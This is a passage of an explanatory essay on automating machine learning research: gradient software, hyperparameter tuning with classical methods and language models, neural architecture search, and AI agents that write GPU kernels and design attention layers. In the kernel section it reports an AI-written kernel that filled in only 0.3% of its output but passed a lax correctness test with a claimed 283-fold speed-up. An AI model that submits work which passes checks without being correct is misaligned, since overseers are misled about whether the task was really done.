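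Software for deriving gradients reached most researchers only in the 2010s. Theano, a Python library that used an optimized form of symbolic differentiation, was among the first to spread widely. Like Theano, Google's TensorFlow had the user lay out the model as a graph of operations. Autograd and later PyTorch let researchers write the model as an ordinary program and recorded its operations as it ran. With these tools, a researcher writes only the forward calculation and calls a function to get the gradient.

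### Forty years between possible and actual

People could have automated the derivation of gradients long before they commonly did. The efficient method dates from around 1970, and a program that applied it was written in 1980, but the method came into general use in machine learning only about forty years after it was developed.

Obscurity explains part of the delay. Linnainmaa's thesis was in Finnish, and an English article followed only in 1976. Werbos struggled for about a decade to publish on backpropagation, according to *backstory of backpropagation*, an online history of the algorithm. Many people also believed that gradients had to take a lot of computation. In 1982, the optimization researcher Philip Wolfe complained of a "common misconception" that computing a function of n variables and its gradient takes about n + 1 times as much work as computing the function alone. With care,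 he said, the ratio was usually 1.5. Griewank rediscovered reverse mode in 1987, after a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much work as the function itself.

But obscurity can't explain why people kept deriving gradients by hand after 1986, when backpropagation was famous. The software wasn't too hard to write, either. Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun had built automatic differentiation into SN, a system for simulating neural networks, by 1988, and by 1996 Argonne had a tool that differentiated Fortran programs. Baydin and colleagues blame the separation between machine learning and automatic differentiation, two fields that were largely unaware of each other and sometimes rediscovered each other's results.

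The available tools also had drawbacks. Careless implementations could make a calculation ten times slower, and memory was scarce. Even in 2016, Pearlmutter described the dominant tools for high-performance work as "brittle and idiosyncratic". Demand probably mattered too. As long as most people trained a few standard kinds of network, one derivation could serve many projects, so a general tool saved little work. It saved much more once researchers began trying new arrangements of layers every week. The explanation about demand is a conjecture, but it fits the fact that the tools spread together with deep learning.

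The delay makes it harder to estimate how fast the boundary moves. By Brooks's test of inherence, deriving gradients by hand was accidental complexity by 1980 at the latest, but researchers were still spending their time on it in 1995. A prediction of their productivity based on what machines could do would have been about twenty years early.

### Judgment or labour?

In *Lecture 6* of a University of Toronto course on neural networks, Roger Grosse compares programming backpropagation by hand to writing assembly language, and says it is worth doing a couple of times to understand what happens underneath. He calls the procedure "entirely mechanical" and says machine learning researchers somehow ignored the tools that automate it for decades, "despite spending countless hours calculating derivatives".

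The comparison with hand coding fits the work better than the attitudes of the people who did it. Nobody in the history of automatic differentiation seems to have defended deriving derivatives by hand as a creative art, as many programmers of the early 1950s defended hand coding. Leibniz already thought in the 1680s that a machine might apply the rules of differentiation. Wengert called the derivation laborious, and fifty years later Baydin and Pearlmutter called it "labor intensive", although most such complaints come from people who were promoting an alternative.

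Deriving gradients by hand did take skill, because someone had to know the calculus, avoid repeating calculations, and find the mistakes. Wolfe's ratio of 1.5 held only "if care is taken" with the quantities that a function and its derivatives share. Hand derivation also influenced the choice of model, since it required a closed formula, which ruled out or severely limited models with loops and branches. A researcher who rejected a promising idea because its gradient would be unmanageable was exercising judgment, but the difficulty came from deriving the gradient by hand.

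The most creative part was discovering that one backward pass is enough to compute the gradient, which several people are credited with. Like the loop analysis in the FORTRAN compiler, this had to be invented only once. The automation of gradients is therefore good evidence that tools can remove hours of skilled thought, which counts against Brooks's test of mental work. It is weak evidence that machines take over what people regard as judgment, because most people who derived gradients by hand would have called it labour.

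### What the tools left to people

In *A Review of Automatic Differentiation and its Efficient Implementation*, Margossian (2018) warns that automatic differentiation "does not, despite its name, fully automate differentiation". A careless implementation can be slow and use too much memory, and hand-coded derivatives are often still the fastest.

Numerical stability is one of the remaining problems. The expression log(e¹⁰⁰⁰ + e¹⁰⁰⁰) equals 1000 + log 2, but e¹⁰⁰⁰ is too large for a computer's standard number formats, so a program that follows the formula literally fails, and so does its derivative. Subtracting the largest exponent first and adding it back at the end avoids the failure. Libraries now include this trick, but somebody had to notice the problem and write the function that way. Another problem arises when a program approximates a curve by joining simpler pieces. Automatic differentiation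 then returns the exact slope of the pieces, which may be a poor estimate of the curve's slope.

People also have to decide which derivative they want. Pearlmutter's example is temporal-difference learning, a method that trains a model to make its current prediction agree with its later one. Differentiating the disagreement directly would adjust both predictions towards each other, but the method requires the later one to stay fixed as a target, so the programmer has to specify that.

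Programmers must also decide whether to save memory by storing only some of the intermediate values and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. In one case that Baydin and colleagues cite, this reduced memory use by up to 95% and increased computation by 33%.

These problems all occur in code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most large models train. GPU programs consist of kernels, small routines that each carry out one operation. An automatic differentiation tool needs a derivative rule for every basic operation, and when engineers fuse several operations into one fast kernel, they usually have to write its backward pass too.

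The best-known example is attention, the operation by which a language model relates each part of a text to every other part. As *AVO* (2026) explains, a naive program for a text of N units builds a table of N × N scores, and moving this table in and out of memory takes most of the time. At 32,768 units, the table has over a billion entries. FlashAttention, a widely used family of kernels, avoids this by processing the scores in small blocks and keeping running totals. Automatic differentiation of the naive program would give correct gradients but would not produce this reorganization.

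Specialists are still improving such backward passes. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) saves a number from the forward pass so that the backward pass can normalize once per row, outside the main loop. With this and other changes, its backward pass for attention without masking ran 10.4% faster than that of FlashAttention-4, the version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *FLAMIA* (2026) describes backward kernels for training with numbers of only a few bits. The team started from an existing forward kernel but developed the backward kernels itself.

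### Kernels written by AI

AI systems now write much of this kind of code, and the best of them write better versions than the experts published. In *D2K-Bench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 26 kernel-writing tasks from training and inference (the running of trained models), including attention. They chose tasks in which experts had found a better algorithm or a better way to move data, so tuning alone would not be enough. Each model worked as an agent that could write, compile, test and revise its code for up to 350 turns without seeing the experts' code.

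Li and colleagues scored kernels by their speed relative to a first working version written by another AI model. The experts' kernels scored 2.33. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra scored 2.68 without help, while the other four models scored between 1.16 and 1.38. Written advice on the experts' designs improved every model's score, raising GPT-6-Astra's to 3.33. So in October 2026 the strongest model beat the experts on average, but still gained about 24% from their ideas. However, the agents had the advantage of being able to time their code on the same workloads that determined the score.

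Agents have also written complete attention kernels. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an agent wrote forward kernels for two generations of Nvidia chips without the usual libraries, so it had to work out the memory layouts and register allocation that a library would supply. These kernels cover only the forward pass. In *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), researchers had eight agents try to improve FlashAttention-4 for models that work on tables of data. Some agents were given an ordered list of changes to try, and others could modify the code freely. In both groups, people chose the operation to improve and the benchmark that measured success.

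Faster kernels speed up only part of training. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on 56 simpler problems. It wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of them and beat the standard software on 22, with a median speed-up of 1.235. They then profiled the training of a language model with 14 billion parameters and found that the operations that such kernels could speed up took only 16.1% of the running time. By Brooks's formula, even kernels that took no time would make training only 1.19 times as fast. They expected a realistic gain of about 2.4%.

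That estimate depends on their decision to count matrix multiplication and FlashAttention as already optimal, which ruled out any improvement to 64.4% of the training time. Stashuk and colleagues' faster attention kernels, though written for a newer chip, suggest that at least part of this time could be reduced.

People still had to check the results in this study. The benchmark accepted any output within a fixed distance of the right answer, and on four of the original 60 problems the right answers were so small that a table of zeros would pass. One AI-written kernel filled in only 0.3% of its output, yet it passed the test with a 283-fold speed-up. Agarwal and colleagues investigated only because a speed-up that large was physically impossible for the operation. Another incorrect kernel, with a believable 1.741-fold speed-up, remained their best result for two days.

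## How far has choosing hyperparameters been mechanized?

Choosing hyperparameters seemed to require much more judgment than deriving gradients. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) wrote that tuning them was often a "black art" that required expert experience, unwritten rules of thumb or brute-force search. Backus had also called the programming of the early 1950s a "black art".

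No formula gives the best learning rate for a new model, so a researcher has to pick some settings, train the model, measure its error on validation data (examples kept out of training) and try again. Much of an expert's skill lies in guessing which settings to try next, so that fewer training runs are wasted, and a program that automates tuning has to replace those guesses. Unlike automatic differentiation, which returns the exact gradient, a tuning program returns only the best settings it has tried. It should be judged by how good those settings are after a given number of trials.

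### Grid search and random search

The simplest program, grid search, takes a few values for each setting and tries every combination. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) named grid search and manual tuning as the most widely used methods of the time, and showed that random trials are more efficient than a grid.

Suppose a model has two settings, of which only the learning rate matters. A grid with three values for each setting takes nine trials but tests only three learning rates, three times each, while nine random trials test nine. If the model trains well only with a learning rate between 0.02 and 0.05, a grid that uses 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 misses that range. A random trial that draws its learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 on a logarithmic scale has about a 20% chance of hitting it, so nine such trials have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.8⁹) of hitting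 it at least once.

Grid search gets worse as the number of hyperparameters grows. With five hyperparameters and three values for each, it takes 243 trials and still tests only three learning rates. The argument for random search depends on some hyperparameters mattering far more than others, and Bergstra and Bengio concluded that most do not matter much. Random search takes no skill once someone has chosen the ranges, so it became the usual baseline for more sophisticated methods.

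### Bayesian optimization

Random search ignores its own results. Bayesian optimization uses them to choose the next trial, as an expert would.

The program starts with a few trials, often random ones. It then fits a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, that predicts the error for any untried settings and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The uncertainty is small near settings the program has tried and large far from them. The program then calculates each candidate's expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the best error so far, counting zero if it doesn't beat it. It trains with the highest-scoring candidate, adds the result to its data and fits the statistical model again. It repeats these steps until it reaches its limit on trials or computing time.

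If the best error so far is b, and the predicted error for a candidate is μ with standard deviation σ, the expected improvement is

σ × [γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)], where γ = (b − μ)/σ

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal. Suppose the best error so far is 20%. One candidate has a predicted error of 19.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which gives an expected improvement of 0.54 points. Another has a predicted error of 21% with a standard deviation of 4 points, which gives 1.15 points. The program tries the second because it has a fair chance of being much better than the best so far, even though its predicted error is worse. A popular variant, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), estimates which settings tend to give good results and which tend to give poor ones, then picks settings that resemble the good ones much more than the poor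 ones.

Snoek and colleagues tested the method on a neural network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. A human expert had carefully tuned this network to an error of 18%, which matched the best published result. The program searched over nine settings, including the learning rate and the length of training, and reached 14.98%. The learning rate it chose was about a hundred times smaller than the expert's.

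They also repeated an earlier team's grid search for a program that sorts documents into topics. The grid's 288 combinations took five to ten hours each, or 60 to 120 processor-days in total. Bayesian optimization found better settings with a fraction of the trials. A third test involved finding patterns in protein sequences. Some earlier researchers had skipped tuning for this task because it took too much computation, a small example of the unattempted work that Luu describes.

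The result on CIFAR-10 shows that a program could beat an expert at choosing these nine numbers. The result covers only one network, though, and the program did not choose that network's design. The method also has its own settings. Snoek and colleagues found that a common assumption about how smoothly the error varies was unrealistic, and replaced it with a weaker one. That choice took expertise, but many later users could reuse it.

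### Why people kept tuning by hand

Ten years later, manual tuning was still the most common method in a survey of 71 machine learning practitioners. Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) ran the survey after interviewing 20 practitioners, and reported both in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*. Bayesian optimization came second, ahead of grid search and random search. Most respondents had used at least three methods, so those who tuned manually often used automatic methods too.

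Nearly all respondents (97%) wanted a better model, but 69% also wanted to understand the model, and they mainly used manual tuning to do so. They could change one setting, watch the effect, form a hypothesis and test it immediately. One interviewee had altered a standard architecture and tuned by hand because nobody knew what problems would come up. These people learned how the model behaved while finding good settings, whereas an automatic tuner mainly gave them the settings.

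Other reasons had little to do with the quality of the search. Connecting a tuning program to a shared computer cluster took extra code. Two academics chose grid search because they would have had to explain Bayesian optimization to their readers. One scientist tuned by hand to avoid arguments with colleagues over computing time. Another interviewee would not accept even a "mega highly optimized" tool if it lacked a convenient online dashboard.

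Some practitioners believed they could beat the programs when each training run was expensive, because they knew their models well. Hasebrook and colleagues knew of no hard evidence that manual tuning outperforms advanced methods, but they noted that the comparison is difficult because people can't fully explain their own choices. Only 31 people finished their survey, so its percentages are rough. It does give a reason for a delay like the one with gradients: a program can match an expert's results long before people find it worth adopting.

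### Reducing the need to tune

Another approach is to reduce the need for a search. Even Bayesian optimization is impractical for the largest models, because a single training run can take weeks. Researchers would like to tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one, but the best learning rate changes with size when networks are set up in the usual way.

A simplified calculation shows why. Each unit in a layer adds up n products of weights and inputs, where n is the layer's width. Common optimizers, the procedures that adjust the weights, move each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If all these changes push the sum the same way and the inputs are about 1 in size, the sum changes by about n times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is a change of 1 for a width of 100, but a change of 100 for a width of 10,000, which can ruin training. Dividing the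 learning rate by 100 brings the wider layer's change back to 1.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, worked out rules for setting each layer's learning rate and starting weights so that the best settings stay nearly the same as the network gets wider. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to a version of the language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The resulting model outperformed the published version, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as the final training. Later work extended the rules to deeper networks, but settings that keep a model from memorizing its training data may still need adjusting for each model size.

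Hyperparameter transfer fits Brooks's account of accidental difficulty well. Much of the work of retuning at each new network size came from how people had parameterized the network, and a better parameterization removed it.

Another option is to use optimizers that need less tuning. AlgoPerf, a competition between training algorithms, has a self-tuning track in which people may not adjust an algorithm for each task, and any tuning the algorithm does itself counts towards its time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg et al., 2025) reports that Schedule-Free AdamW won this track. Researchers usually lower the learning rate during training on a schedule that depends on when training will end. Schedule-Free AdamW averages the model's parameters over time instead, so nobody has to decide in advance when training will end. Its designers still had to find values for its other settings,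 but one set of values had to work for every task.

### Language models as tuners

Classical tuners use only the results of their own trials. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about how people train neural networks, so it may start with better guesses. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a small demonstration of this idea in which a coding agent works on the program that trains a small language model. The agent edits the program, trains for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the result improves. It repeats this about 100 times in a night and can change any part of the program, including the architecture and the optimizer.

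Kahn (2026) reported in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Critics replied that researchers in automated machine learning (AutoML) had used such loops for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker because this agent could write arbitrary code and learn from its earlier experiments.

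In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested that claim on Karpathy's own task. They gave nine tuning methods 24 hours of computing each and ran each method three times. Some could adjust only 14 settings, while one let a language model rewrite the whole training program. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The table shows some of the average results, including further runs with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time.

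| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | – | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing code | Whole program | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | Whole program | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

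The smaller language model, Qwen3.5-27B, did worse than random search when it had to choose from the 14 settings, because it made only small changes to the starting point. Opus 4.6 did far better with the freedom to edit code, and is better described as tied with TPE. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that it fell short of TPE, but the gap of 0.0002 is much smaller than the variation between runs.

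The best result came from a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model. CMA-ES is a classical method that draws new trials around a central guess and tracks which settings tend to improve together. The language model was given this information and could replace the settings CMA-ES suggested in 30% of the trials. It once changed a batch size (the number of examples processed at once) from 61 to 64, a power of two that suits the hardware. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the trials, the result was worse than that of CMA-ES alone. The models seemed to contribute useful knowledge but to be poor at keeping track of a long search.

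Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, found another reason for caution when they tuned standard classifiers on eight tabular datasets. The language model's first trial used a default configuration that a person had chosen before the program called the model. Accuracy after that trial was 88.7%, against 83.7% for random search. When random search started from the same default, the language model's lead disappeared within five trials, and after 12 it was 0.37 percentage points behind. On one dataset the language model stayed near the default, while random search found settings that were about nine points more accurate.

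Later studies favour language models more clearly, at least when trials are few. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, adapted neural networks that predict the solutions of physical equations. With 20 trials each, a DeepSeek model beat random search in all 36 comparisons and TPE in 35. No method here started from a default configuration, and the model's first proposal typically beat about 92% of random configurations. The model also used the scores of earlier trials, since its next proposal changed when the researchers swapped them.

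However, they did not give TPE a sensible default, the control that removed the language model's lead on tabular data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compares the two methods from the same starting configuration. On a small language model, the language-model tuner reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial, while TPE reached 0.9808 on its twenty-second and did not improve in the remaining eight. This suggests that the tuner's advantage can come from more than a good default, though the evidence is from a single experimental configuration.

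*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed only five trials on each of 30 tasks taken from published research code. On its scale, 0 matches the starting settings and 1 matches the reference result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, while random search scored −0.034 and TPE −0.113. But Huai and colleagues scored the last trial instead of the best one, which is unfair to random search, since its last trial is no better on average than its first. TPE also had little chance to learn, because its usual implementation makes the first ten trials at random. The agents also had the advantage of reading the training logs.

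Language models have also tuned training for speed. *ATTUNE* (2026) gave an agent and several classical methods equal budgets of GPU time to make the training of large models faster. On MiniMax-M2, the agent's average gain was about three times that of the best alternative, and overall it used about half as much GPU time as any other tuner. A different system of language-model agents found no improvement on the other model, GLM-4.5, where random search found some, so the design of the agent evidently matters as much as the use of a language model.

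Together, these comparisons suggest that language models help most when there is time for only a few trials, and that classical methods catch up when there are many. Large training runs allow few trials, so an expert's guesses used to matter most there. The evidence for this pattern is still indirect, because the studies differed in their models and tasks as well as in their number of trials.

### What people still set

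Programs can now choose hyperparameter values at least as well as many experts, but people usually still decide where to search, what to measure and how much computing to use.

The search space limits what a tuner can find. Ferreira and colleagues had a program extract the 14 settings from Karpathy's code, but chose the ranges themselves, such as 4 to 24 layers for the network's depth. Even when a language model runs the search, people may still restrict it. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), the quality of the result depended partly on the constraints the human researcher wrote into the prompt.

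Agents that can edit code are much less bound by this limit. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) compared Karpathy's original loop with a newer system on the same hardware, again with five minutes per run. The original loop stopped improving at about 0.977 bits per byte after roughly 255 runs, while the newer system reached 0.934. That is well below anything Ferreira and colleagues found with 14 settings, though they used different hardware. The original agent could also edit the code, so the newer system's advantage over it came from making better use of that freedom.

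Hyperparameters may matter less than the choice of architecture. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments in which two agents built detectors for car collisions in dashcam video. Differences in architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in performance, and hyperparameters for 6%. These shares depend on the available options, which included some components that were very poor for the task. If all the architectures had been good, hyperparameters would have accounted for more of the variation.

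People also choose the objective. Karpathy put the code that measures bits per byte in a file that the agent is not supposed to modify. Ferreira and colleagues chose a score of 100 bits per byte for runs that crashed for lack of memory, so that the tuners would learn to avoid them. Some aims are hard to express as a score. One practitioner whom Hasebrook and colleagues interviewed tuned by hand because the model's output had to behave smoothly, which was hard to formalize.

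The time allowed for each run affects which settings a search selects. With five minutes per run, a search favours models that learn quickly on the machine being used, and Karpathy warns that results from different machines are not comparable. A large model that trains for weeks may need other settings. Someone therefore has to decide how long the trial runs should be and which of their results to trust at full scale.

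## What happened when machines began to design architectures?

A list of settings can describe an architecture, so a program can search over architectures much as it searches over learning rates. But architecture design is the most disputed of the three machine learning cases. Programs have repeatedly found networks that beat hand-made ones, yet people designed the architecture behind today's language models.

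### The controller and its 12,800 networks

The modern work began with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), which searched for networks to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Such networks are mostly made of convolutional layers, in which small grids of weights called filters slide across the image and respond to local patterns. A separate network, the controller, generated a design one choice at a time. For each layer it chose the filters' height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, their number from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and which earlier layers supplied the input. That gives 64 combinations per layer before counting the connections, or about 10²⁷ designs for a 15-layer network.

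The program then built the network, trained it for 50 passes through the data and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images kept out of training. This accuracy determined the controller's reward. Nobody can differentiate accuracy with respect to a choice between two filter sizes, so the program used trial and error. It compared each reward with a running average of earlier ones. If recent networks averaged 90% and a new one reached 92%, the program made all choices in the new design slightly more likely. After thousands of networks, the controller was more likely to make the choices that tended to go with high accuracy.

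The search trained 12,800 networks, using 800 GPUs at once. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, the search ran for two weeks and started a wave of similar research. The best network had an error of 3.65%. DenseNet, a network designed by hand with a similar layout, had an error of 3.74%, though a version with an extra parameter-saving technique had already reached 3.46%.

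People had made many of the design decisions. For the best network, Zoph and Le fixed the position of two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and had the controller design 13 blocks of three layers instead of 39 separate layers. The network's error was 4.47%, well above DenseNet's. It fell below DenseNet's, to 3.65%, only after they added 40 filters to every layer. Widening a network is routine, and the controller had found an arrangement worth widening, but people made that change. More freedom didn't help the controller either, as the error rose from 5.50% to 6.01% when the controller could also choose how far the filters moved at each step.

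### Random search as a rival

Later methods cut the computation needed for a search from thousands of GPU-days to a few. Many of them, including the well-known ENAS and DARTS, used weight sharing. They trained one large network that contained all the candidate designs, then judged each candidate by running only its part of the network.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked whether these methods were better than random search. Earlier comparisons had tested only a few random architectures. The ENAS team had tried one, and the DARTS team had tried 8 on a language task and 24 on images. Li and Talwalkar stopped weak candidates early, which let them try more than 300 designs on the language task with the same two GPU-days that DARTS used.

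The score on that task was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Random search reached 56.4, compared with published scores of 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. Random search with weight sharing reached 55.5, but a second run with different random seeds reached only 56.5. On CIFAR-10, DARTS did slightly better, with an average error of 2.76% compared with 2.85% for random search with weight sharing. A hand-designed language network had already reached a perplexity of 54.4, better than any of the searched networks, though its improved output layer might have lowered their perplexity too.

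Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

These results count against the elaborate search algorithms, but not against mechanization. Random search is also a program, and it picked good designs without human help. But people had decided which designs it could pick from, because Li and Talwalkar used the same hand-designed search spaces as DARTS.

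### What the search space and the training recipe contributed

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, measured how much the search added to what people had supplied. They took eight search methods and five image datasets. For each combination, they let the method find eight architectures, drew eight more at random from the same search space, and trained all of them with the same recipe. They reported the relative improvement:

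100 × (accuracy of searched networks − accuracy of random networks) / accuracy of random networks

If the random networks average 97.0% and the searched ones 97.3%, the improvement is about 0.3%. Most results were about this small. The largest gain was 2.87% and the largest loss 3.44%. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the searched networks did worse than the random ones.

Yang and colleagues then examined the search space that DARTS uses, where people fix how a network stacks copies of a small unit called a cell, and the search chooses the operations inside the cell. They trained 214 random architectures from this space on CIFAR-10, and accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Retraining the same designs with a different random seed changed their ranking considerably, so many of the differences between them were too small to mean much.

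The training recipe mattered far more than the search method. Tricks such as hiding part of each image, training for longer and widening the network raised the accuracy of random architectures by over three percentage points, while the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the full set of tricks, the best of eight random architectures came within 0.25 points of the best published result.

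Yang and colleagues also replaced the list of operations with a deliberately poor one, and accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed structure of the cell probably accounted for most of the accuracy. So the skill lay largely in knowing what kind of network to build and how to train it, which people had decided before the search began.

The result depends on how narrow these search spaces were. If every candidate is good, no search can gain much. A search can gain more when some candidates are very poor, as in Li's experiments with collision detectors, but the people who build search spaces usually try to keep such candidates out.

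### The transformer came from people

Zoph and Le also searched for a network to process language. Most language networks at the time were recurrent, meaning they read a text one word at a time and carried a summary forward. The controller designed the cell that updates this summary. At each step, it chose either addition or multiplication and one of four simple functions. There were about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. The best one beat the standard hand-made cell, and when Zoph and Le put it into Google's translation system without further tuning, translation quality improved slightly.

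In 2017, a team of mostly Google researchers introduced the transformer, also for translation. It dropped the recurrent cell and relied on attention, which lets each position in a text draw directly on the others. Zoph and Le's controller searched for better recurrent cells, and it could not have found the transformer however long it ran, because every candidate took only the current word and the carried-forward state as input.

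Later searches started from the transformer and improved it somewhat. The search that produced the Evolved Transformer in 2019 used 200 of Google's TPU chips and cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). That paper's own search cost about $1,250 and produced a design that did slightly better in three of four runs.

*Primer* (2021) reports a search for more efficient transformers for language modelling. Two changes gave most of the gain. The more effective one was to square the output of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so that an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −2 gives 0. The other was to add a small convolution inside attention that blends information from neighbouring positions. Both changes improve the transformer but keep its basic design. People had already proposed a more general form of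 the squared function.

People have also kept inventing new kinds of layer. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay on the transformer's successors, describes production models that mix attention with newer hand-made layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention. In September 2026, Sakana AI (2026), a research company whose co-founder Llion Jones helped invent the transformer, still described the current approach to AI as scaling up the transformer and argued that further breakthroughs might require looking elsewhere.

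### Language models as designers

A language model that writes code isn't confined to a list of options, so it can propose a kind of layer that nobody listed.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of this type, though its main successes were not in architecture. It keeps a population of programs, has language models modify the better ones, and scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically provides the scoring program. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists its applications as data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication kernels, circuit design and compiler-generated code. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) says that AlphaEvolve's changes usually stay within one function or a short piece of code. Testing a new architecture, by contrast, means changing a large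 program and training a whole model.

Using AlphaEvolve also took a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of its use in mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

#### ASI-Arch and its critics

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind *ASI-Evolve*, describes ASI-Arch, which uses language models to design linear attention layers. The computation in ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it as it processes the text, so its computation grows in proportion to the length. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a hand-designed layer that corrects its memory whenever the memory predicts a value wrongly.

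ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. The team retested about 150 of the designs at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. Across 14 accuracy benchmarks, the best of these averaged 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet, while the human-designed Mamba2 averaged 0.34 points above DeltaNet.

The paper first appeared as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a reference to the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016 with moves that surprised experts. Critics objected that the winning designs were elaborate combinations of familiar parts and that such small gains could be due to chance. They also pointed out that one language model graded another's designs, which could reward a persuasive description. This grade made up a third of each design's score.

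The figures in the revised paper support some of this criticism. Across the five large models, the average gain was 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search but only 0.29 points on six new ones. The five designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the slower designs used more computing time, which may explain part of their advantage. Two shorter reruns of the search went similarly, but they don't establish whether a difference of a few tenths of a point between large models is more than chance.

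Xu and colleagues also had a language model trace where the ideas came from. It attributed 51.7% of the design components to a library of about 100 human papers, 38.2% to the system's own experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the share from original ideas fell to 6.6%. These labels are only one model's estimates, but they fit the designs. ASI-Arch improved on DeltaNet, which people had designed, mostly by adding extra paths and ways to switch between them.

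#### A smaller search with better controls

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra, to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a more recent layer from the same family. Each agent's instructions gave it a different scientific background, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The agents shared their results but kept private notes. The comparison was fairer than ASI-Arch's because every design received the same amount of computation and none could take more than 1.2 times as long per training step as the original.

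The team tested 63 designs. The best, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, shared memory that contributes the same information to every query. The two memories jointly predict a value, and the shared memory learns from the error first. If they predict 7 and the right value is 10, the shared memory might correct 1 of the missing 3, leaving the original memory to correct the other 2. An earlier version updated the original memory first, which improved language modelling but weakened reasoning and retrieval. Another agent noticed the trade-off and reversed the order.

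The table compares this design with three hand-made ones at 1.3 billion parameters, nearly nine times the size used in the search. Lower perplexity is better, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by | People | People | People | AI agents |
| Perplexity, WikiText | 16.27 | 16.05 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
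| Perplexity, LAMBADA | 12.04 | 11.66 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 53.73 | 53.90 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Retrieval, artificial tasks | 54.99 | 59.11 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Retrieval, real documents | 33.17 | 32.47 | 32.52 | 33.41 |

The agents' design has the best result in every row. Like the human-made designs beside it, it improves on an existing family of architectures. Its gains are about as large as theirs, except for Gated DeltaNet-2's large gain on artificial retrieval. Most published work on architectures consists of improvements like these, and by October 2026 AI agents could make them.

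People still influenced the result by choosing the objective. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search but scored designs on language modelling alone, the agents found a different layer. At the smaller size, it was much better on LAMBADA but worse on WikiText, reasoning and retrieval.

#### Machines that write the search space

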